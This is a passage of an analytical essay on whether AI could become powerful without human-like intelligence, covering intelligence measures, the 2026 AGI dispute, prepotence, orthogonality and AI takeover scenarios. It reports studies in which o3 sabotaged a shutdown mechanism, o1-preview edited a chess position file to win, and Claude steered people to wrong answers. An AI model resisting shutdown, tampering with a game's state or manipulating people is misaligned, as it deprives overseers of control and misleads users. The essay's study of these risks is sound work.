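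The formula places no limits on how the agent works inside. It could be a neural network, a person pressing keys or something nobody has thought of. It also allows very different agents to tie. Suppose there were only three environments, and two invented agents earned these rewards in them:

| Environment | *K* (bits) | Weight | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
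| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Real environments would need far longer programs, but adding a thousand bits to each program would shrink both scores by the same factor, so the agents would still tie. They are equally intelligent by this measure, although one cannot bargain at all. Which one would be more powerful depends on how much bargaining matters where they are.

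Breadth matters a lot in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. It ranks below a crude program that just keeps a table of the actions it has tried and the reward that followed each one.

The formula is an awkward guide to power in the actual world, however, because it gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. A program that described human society would be enormously long, and every ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand. An agent could therefore dominate our world and add almost nothing to its score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing what the human senses deliver. If people scored poorly, they would have great power without great universal intelligence.

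Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language, because a description that is short in one language may be longer in another. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for any reasonable language, but in the example above, one bit is enough to break the tie. If another language needed two bits for the bargaining game and three for the pattern game, the steady agent would still score 0.30 and the uneven one would drop to 0.20.

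### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any single scale will run into this problem. They accept something close to Legg and Hutter's starting point, that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and that it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But turning this into one number requires listing the kinds of task, deciding how much each one counts and choosing a way to combine them. For any ranking these choices produce, other choices that are about as plausible will produce a very different one. They ask, for instance, whether skill at seeing objects in a cluttered room belongs on the same scale as skill at word puzzles.

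People, too, succeed only in a narrow range of settings, so they are not a neutral standard. Human plans fail quickly deep in the sea or high in the sky, and no human can talk to dolphins by echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI the strangest so far. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

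Their objection would be weaker if abilities rose and fell together, because most reasonable ways of weighting them would then produce similar rankings. Krakauer (2026) looked for this pattern in language models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and found that a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. In people, a single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores on a set of mental tests.

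Much of this could be because later models are better at everything. When Krakauer compared models from the same period on four of the tests, the figure was 92 per cent for those released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so the drop may be due to chance. The tests were also all written, so a single number may summarise their results quite well but be a poor guide to anything else, such as the work of Epoch's staff.

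Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre error does not by itself show that a system lacks great general ability, and that an excellent result on one kind of test does not show that it has such ability. One of their examples is that slight changes to a photograph can fool image classifiers. Marcus has cited such cases as evidence that the systems' learning is superficial, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot detect. People also make ridiculous mistakes about optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. A high IQ score may go with wider abilities in humans, but the same link need not hold in machines.

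This is right about single errors, but not about a pattern of errors or an error that an opponent can exploit. An amateur beat KataGo by exploiting one strange gap in its otherwise superhuman play.

### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026, a public dispute arose over how strange a system can be and still have general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth across domains and real skill within them, but not perfection, mastery of every field, superiority to humans or human-like workings.

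They judge machines as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence from behaviour, and they sort that evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Met by February 2026, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few people meet it either |

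For the lowest tier, they could cite a 2025 experiment at their own university, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. They could also reasonably claim the highest tier, at least in mathematics, because of the proofs that models produced later in 2026.

Marcus, writing with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, soon replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse good results on tests with flexible competence in the world. They describe a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but they stayed confident where the evidence was thin, while people tended to hold back. The three also complain that Chen and colleagues consider behaviour but not what produces it, and that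 they depart from the original meaning of AGI, for which the three cite Legg and Hutter. But Legg and Hutter's definition also considers only behaviour, so it fits poorly with the first of these complaints.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes the objection about mechanism more sharply. He argues that we credit other people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what a language model does because we know it works by predicting tokens. He would accept that a machine is generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. By that standard, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience could fully explain their behaviour. Developers can also know how they train a network without knowing what it has learned to do. Leon Bergen, one of the four who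 wrote the commentary, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful".

In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises the old case of a giant look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible message. It would converse perfectly with no intelligence, so he concludes that intelligence cannot consist in producing good output. A table for every message of 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30, would need about 10^1,477 entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows that nobody could build the table and says this is beside the point. He is right as far as the meaning of the word "intelligence" is concerned, but the size matters to the question of power, because a machine that replies well to messages nobody has sent before must be doing something other than looking them up. And if the table did exist, its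 advice would be as useful as a person's.

Another critic, in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), thinks it unfair to compare machines with people because machines have so much more data, memory and energy. The critic likens this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection has some force as a point about intelligence, but it doesn't rule out powerful machines, just as a cannonball can reach its target without flying like a bird.

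Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, found what may be the commentary's weakest spot. The commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias, although its own definition is centred on humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, suggests a solution that fits well with Chilson and Schwitzgebel. It treats human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities, so the answer to the commentary's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

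If Chen and colleagues are right, step 2 is less appealing, because general intelligence would have appeared in a form quite unlike human intelligence. But their view also counts against readily inferring power from general intelligence, since the models of early 2026 did not control the world. Chen and colleagues compare these models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while only answering questions. Such an oracle has power only through the people who consult it.

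### Power defined by its effects

A definition of dangerous AI can avoid this dispute by not mentioning intelligence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system "prepotent" if using it would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions. The change must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It must also be unstoppable, meaning that no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if they all agreed to try. By "system" they mean any collection of automated decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate, so a prepotent system need not be a single machine with a plan.

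Superintelligence, by contrast, means being much better than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger think some much narrower sets of abilities could be enough for prepotence, and they describe three:

- Technological autonomy: outdoing the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals.
- Replication speed: copying itself and using up resources faster than people can respond.
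- Social acumen: manipulating nations into handing over control, suddenly or little by little.

They illustrate the second with a virus, which needs only to get past the immune system to destroy an animal far more intelligent than itself. Disease can also wipe out whole species. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues attributed the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species to disease caused by skin fungi, which have no minds.

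These cases are good evidence that unstoppable harm does not require a human-like mind. They are weaker evidence about power in the sense of the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, because a fungus can bring about only one. Technological autonomy and social acumen are closer to that kind of power. But a sceptic also has the best chance of showing that these abilities require a human-like mind, since manipulating people may require thinking as they do.

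*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the steps it takes and the physical parts that carry them out. A machine can be human-like at one level and not at the others. To manipulate people, it would have to predict what they will do, a problem that people also solve. But it would not necessarily have to take the same steps, just as an angler can fool a trout without thinking like one.

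Critch and Krueger say that prepotent AI is probably possible in principle, since there is no obvious reason why evolution should have made humans the best possible controllers of their surroundings. This is a reasonable argument against the view that only a human-like mind could have such power, but it does not show that anyone is close to building a machine that has it. Epoch's tests suggest that models cannot yet replace one of its employees, let alone outdo the world's best experts combined. An AI would also need computers and electricity to replicate rapidly, and people still largely control both.

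A much more capable machine might still find it harder to gain power than to solve problems. Selman expects superintelligence in mathematics and science, but doubts that it would offer superintelligent insight into income inequality or that a superintelligent politician would win every debate. Some problems may be as hard for machines as for people, because people disagree about what would count as solving them. But human politicians can win without solving these problems, and a machine that aimed only to win would not need to solve them either.

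## The case that the sceptics' limits also limit non-human intelligence

In the first edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine could not take over without human-like intelligence. They discuss the "Singularity", the idea that machines will design ever more intelligent machines until people lose control of them. In the early stages, they say, an AI designing a better AI would need people's help with a series of very complicated goals, so it would have to communicate with them persuasively. They argue that only AGI could do this, and that AGI is impossible.

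An AI would plausibly need human help, since people still run the chip factories and power stations. But it would hardly need to persuade anyone to make AI more capable, because AI companies already spend enormous sums on that. Whether only AGI could do the rest depends on what AGI means. Landgrebe and Smith count a system as AGI if it equals human intelligence, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. A machine very unlike a person could meet the second condition. Their argument therefore limits non-human intelligence only if their reasons for thinking AGI impossible also apply to such machines.

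### Which arguments carry over

The same check is possible for each of the main sceptical arguments. Suppose that all of them are sound:

| Argument | What it would limit | Would it limit a powerful non-human system? |
|---|---|---|
| The Ingenia theorem | Learning to behave as people do from data on human behaviour | Not if the system learns from results instead |
| Language models lack human grammar | Resemblance to human speakers | No |
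| Text alone cannot convey meaning | Systems that learn only from text | Not if the system also learns by acting |
| Machines lack a human body | Seeing the world as people do, and perhaps some physical skills | Only in tasks that need such a body |
| Nobody can model complex systems | Any machine in open, changing surroundings | Yes |
| Only living things have goals of their own | Any machine that is not alive | Yes, if power requires such goals |

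A program rewarded whenever its code works is not being trained to match anyone's behaviour, so the theorem has little bearing on it. A defender of the theorem could reply that learning which actions succeed may also be intractable. It is intractable in general, but if human learning is a form of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, people face the same limit and have still done well enough in the environments they actually live in.

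Landgrebe and Smith's claim about complex systems is much broader. They even rule out obtaining "so-far undescribed kinds of non-human intelligence" by building some other kind of complex system. The evidence from weather forecasting and conversation counts against the full claim. A sceptic can still defend a more modest one, that machines lack a few particular abilities needed to gain great power.

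### Opponents who change their behaviour

One such ability is coping with real novelty. Rivals, customers and governments change what they do in response to a machine's actions, whereas a theorem stays the same while the machine works on it. If a system had learned how people behaved last year, its own actions might have since changed that behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith's warning that the future may not resemble the training data is most convincing in these cases.

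The Go program KataGo shows how hard it can be to fix a weakness. After an amateur beat it with an unusual tactic, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending it, including training it on the attacks. In 2024 they reported that newly trained attackers could beat all three. An opponent looking for weaknesses will produce far more awkward cases than chance does.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also cite evidence from software. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the top systems scored about 80 per cent. It had found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it audited, all of which a strong model often failed. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a newer test that used private code, leading models at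 first scored only about 23 per cent.

This evidence is mixed. The memorised solutions made the models look better than they were, but some of the flawed tests made them look worse by rejecting correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the newer problems were also harder. Low scores on a new test can rise later, as they did on the ARC video games.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests made from constantly renewed material because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this claim is false, since no training data contained Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. But they also doubt that a learning system can stay reliable while conditions keep changing, and one new proof does not settle whether it can.

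A good test would have a system run a small business for two years against human competitors who are looking for its mistakes. Its developers should be free to retrain it, since people learn on the job too. If human managers adapted but new tricks repeatedly fooled the machine, the sceptics would have found a limit that affects how powerful machines can be. If the machine kept up, its lack of a model of the whole economy would matter very little.

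### A will of its own

Landgrebe and Smith also deny that a machine could "will" a takeover. *Where there's no will, there's no way* (Thomson, 2023), an interview about their book, presents this as another mathematical result, on the grounds that AI consists of algorithms and so nothing like the human will can exist in a machine. In their reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, Landgrebe and Smith treat consciousness as necessary for a will and say machines will never have it. They compare the mind that people see in a computer to the value of a banknote, which exists only because people treat the paper as money.

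Even if the comparison is right, a banknote still has real effects, such as buying groceries. A computer's effects depend less on what people think of it than a banknote's do. A program that shuts down a power station does so whether or not anyone believes it has a mind.

A more practical version of the argument starts from Mitchell's claim in The Yale Review that a language model has no "self-generated desires or motivations". If a machine wants nothing, it will do nothing until somebody gives it a task, so it might seem that people must stay in charge.

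But people can start something they cannot stop. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself between computers. A design mistake made it spread much more aggressively than he had intended, and it brought thousands of machines to a halt. The program had no will and its goal came from Morris, yet he lost control of it almost at once. Other people removed it within days, but it could do only a few things and could not respond to their efforts.

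A more capable system might respond to the threat of being switched off, even if it had only an ordinary task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so staying on is useful for the task, and nobody has to build in a wish to survive.

Researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, tested something similar in 2025. They gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 runs out of 100. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7. Training had probably rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and a shutdown would have left this one unfinished, which would explain the sabotage without assuming a desire to live.

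The set-up was artificial, and the researchers could have shut the system down at any time. It would be much stronger evidence if systems in ordinary use took such steps, persisted when people intervened, and succeeded. If even very capable systems reliably stopped whenever people told them to, the sceptics could reasonably say that these systems lacked something needed for independent power, whether or not they called it a will.

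### Could a machine be powerful without questioning its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, defend a different connection between goals and power. They set out the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival roughly as follows:

1. AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. An agent at any level of intelligence could have any goal.
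3. So such AI is a threat to human survival.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise and instrumental intelligence (skill at reaching a given goal) in the second. They therefore try using one meaning throughout.

If the intelligence in question is general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that there are better ways to spend a life. A machine with every human ability and more should be able to do the same, so it might not keep the goal it started with.

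Now suppose the intelligence in question is instrumental. The best Go programs have plenty of that, but they consider nothing beyond the board. To be a threat, such a program would have to take account of facts outside the game, for example that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general would fail to notice that some things matter more than winning at Go.

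If this argument is right, a machine able to escape human control would also be able to think about right and wrong. A machine powerful enough to be dangerous would then be more like us than people who fear it suppose.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about ethics, but he doubts that this would change what it ultimately wants. If a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considered switching to preserving ecosystems, it would have only one standard for comparing the two goals, the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. An exception would be if a stronger machine threatened to smash it, but offered to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it switched.

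He also distinguishes considering a statement from believing it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, a machine that judged everything by Go victories could understand the claim that killing everyone would be bad and reject it, because by that measure the killing would do no harm.

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would have to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a machine that followed it might turn our brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

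He is right that understanding ethics does not make an agent ethical, since a skilled confidence trickster understands trust well. But his reply assumes that the machine has one fixed goal, and he concedes that this makes part of his reasoning circular. Today's language models do not seem to have a single fixed goal. Training gives them many tendencies, some of which conflict, so their aims might shift as people's do. Müller and Cannon would then be right that a machine could come to reject its original goal, but the new one might be worse.

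Their point about stepping outside the game holds for Go programs, but language models can already do it to some extent. In another Palisade experiment in 2025, researchers told o1-preview to win against a powerful chess program and gave it access to the computer running the game. In some games, o1-preview edited the file that recorded the position so that it was winning. It acted outside the game, and no judgement that cheating was wrong stopped it.

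Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

### Winning people over

A machine that depended on people would have to persuade, deceive or frighten them, so a poor understanding of people could be a serious weakness. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

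An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues from the same year gives some reason for doubt. People took an online quiz while chatting with either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chat partner tried to steer them towards a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, and quiz takers could earn one for correct answers. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner was promoting about 68 per cent of the time when the partner was Claude, compared with about 60 per cent when it was a person. Claude was also better at leading them to wrong answers, which reduced their chances of a bonus.

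Persuading people in a quiz is very different from persuading a general to hand over an army, because the stakes were small and the quiz takers could not ask a friend for advice. A more informative test would be whether a model could get people to make serious mistakes over several months, when they knew what it was trying to do and could warn one another. The result would not depend on whether the model understood them as a friend does.

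### Machines that depend on human knowledge

Even a persuasive machine gets most of its information from people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes large models more like libraries or markets than intelligent agents. A market price sums up what many people know about supply and demand, and a buyer can use it without knowing how anyone makes the goods. Similarly, a language model sums up a vast amount of writing and lets people rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

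Farrell and his co-authors think that people and other animals, by contrast, explore a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals. Imitation is useful only because someone has first come up with something worth imitating. The four argue that making models larger will not give them these abilities, but they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have them one day.

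Their account fits a model trained on text and human ratings better than one that learns by having its proofs or programs checked. AlphaZero found new ideas in chess without any human games to summarise. The recent results in mathematics also added to what people knew, though one of them used a tool that human mathematicians had built for the purpose. One test would be whether AI systems could keep making discoveries in a field for years after people stopped contributing to it. If progress soon stopped, the comparison with a library would be much more convincing.

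AI could be like a market and still be powerful. Farrell and Shalizi note in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as social technology*, that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions but often seem monstrous to the people who fare worst under them. Nobody wanted the Great Depression, and governments struggled for years to end it. So something can have great effects and be very hard to control without being an agent. However, a market consists of people buying and selling, so it could not continue without them.

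### Power through tools and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most direct case that an intelligent machine need not be powerful. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide intelligence into "capability and power" and reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better tools. On this view, AI is another such tool, and control will stay mainly with people and organisations. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI, using audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each system can access.

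Narayanan and Kapoor also have a good answer to stories about paperclips. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system with so little common sense would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. So a system might need common sense to gain power, even if it doesn't need it to solve hard problems, because people won't hand over important work to a system that lacks it.

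Radiology shows that a machine's ability and its influence can differ greatly. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because machines would do better within five years. Mitchell reports that ten years later AI had replaced no radiologists and there was a shortage of them. In slides for a talk, Narayanan suggests that this is not because radiologists are better at any known skill, and that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He also points out that it took decades for most office work to move to the internet.

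This is a good reason to expect AI's influence to grow more slowly than its test scores, but a weaker reason to think that people will keep control. Trying systems out in small jobs protects people only if the systems behave the same way in large ones, and only if people are willing to wait for the results. A company or an army that fears falling behind a rival may not be. And if human power comes from tools rather than brains, a machine that can use the same tools does not need a human-like brain to be powerful.

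Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) that human intelligence belongs to groups more than to individuals. Scientists rely on shared methods, on one another's criticism and on a language that took thousands of years to develop. They write that AI systems process information in isolation and take no part in this cooperation. They add that about 80 per cent of online content is in ten languages, so models learn from a narrow part of humanity.

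The argument raises the standard a machine would have to meet, because a machine that could beat any single person would still face billions of people who can work together. But the claim that AI systems work in isolation is out of date. The sixteen copies of Claude that wrote a compiler divided up the work and left notes for one another. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that people and AI systems may already be producing material on the internet from which an AI culture could grow. Models' narrow range of languages is a real gap, but it would not necessarily stop them from gaining power, since conquerors have often ruled people whose languages they could not speak.

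Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also warn that models will run short of human text, and that training them on each other's output will multiply their errors. That is a real danger where nothing corrects the errors. AlphaZero avoided this problem when it learned chess entirely from its own games, because the rules determined who had won. There is no such simple test of whether a policy or a business plan is good.

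People can have power over those they depend on. A dictator would be helpless if all his soldiers, tax collectors and farmers stopped obeying at once, but they rarely do, because each is afraid to be the first. How much power an AI system could have therefore depends partly on how easily people could stop cooperating with it. A bank or hospital could test this with a drill, switching off its AI for a week to see whether the staff could manage. If they could, people would still be in control there. They would be losing control if such drills became too dangerous to hold, even if the system was nothing like a human mind.

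### Harm from limited systems

Gärdenfors, too, writes in *Kan AI tänka?* that AI and robots will not take over by becoming too intelligent, although they might do so because people are too stupid. He thinks we should fear how people use AI rather than AI itself. His joke implies that machines could take over without being very intelligent, though he may not have intended this.

Very simple programs have already done serious harm. In the 2010s the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The program often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who had earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they were out of work and properly claiming benefits. The government wrongly demanded about 1.7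 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. The program had no goals of its own. Officials chose to use it and ignored warnings that it was unlawful, so the case supports Gärdenfors.

The collapse of the American trading firm Knight Capital fits his view less well. On 1 August 2012, a faulty installation of its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The program acted faster than staff could work out what was wrong, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. People had made the original mistake, but nobody was using the program to do this. Landgrebe and Smith quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worries less about robot overlords than about software that isn't "smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on complex human institutions". On that view, a machine's lack of common sense is itself dangerous, and becomes more so as people give such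 machines more to do.
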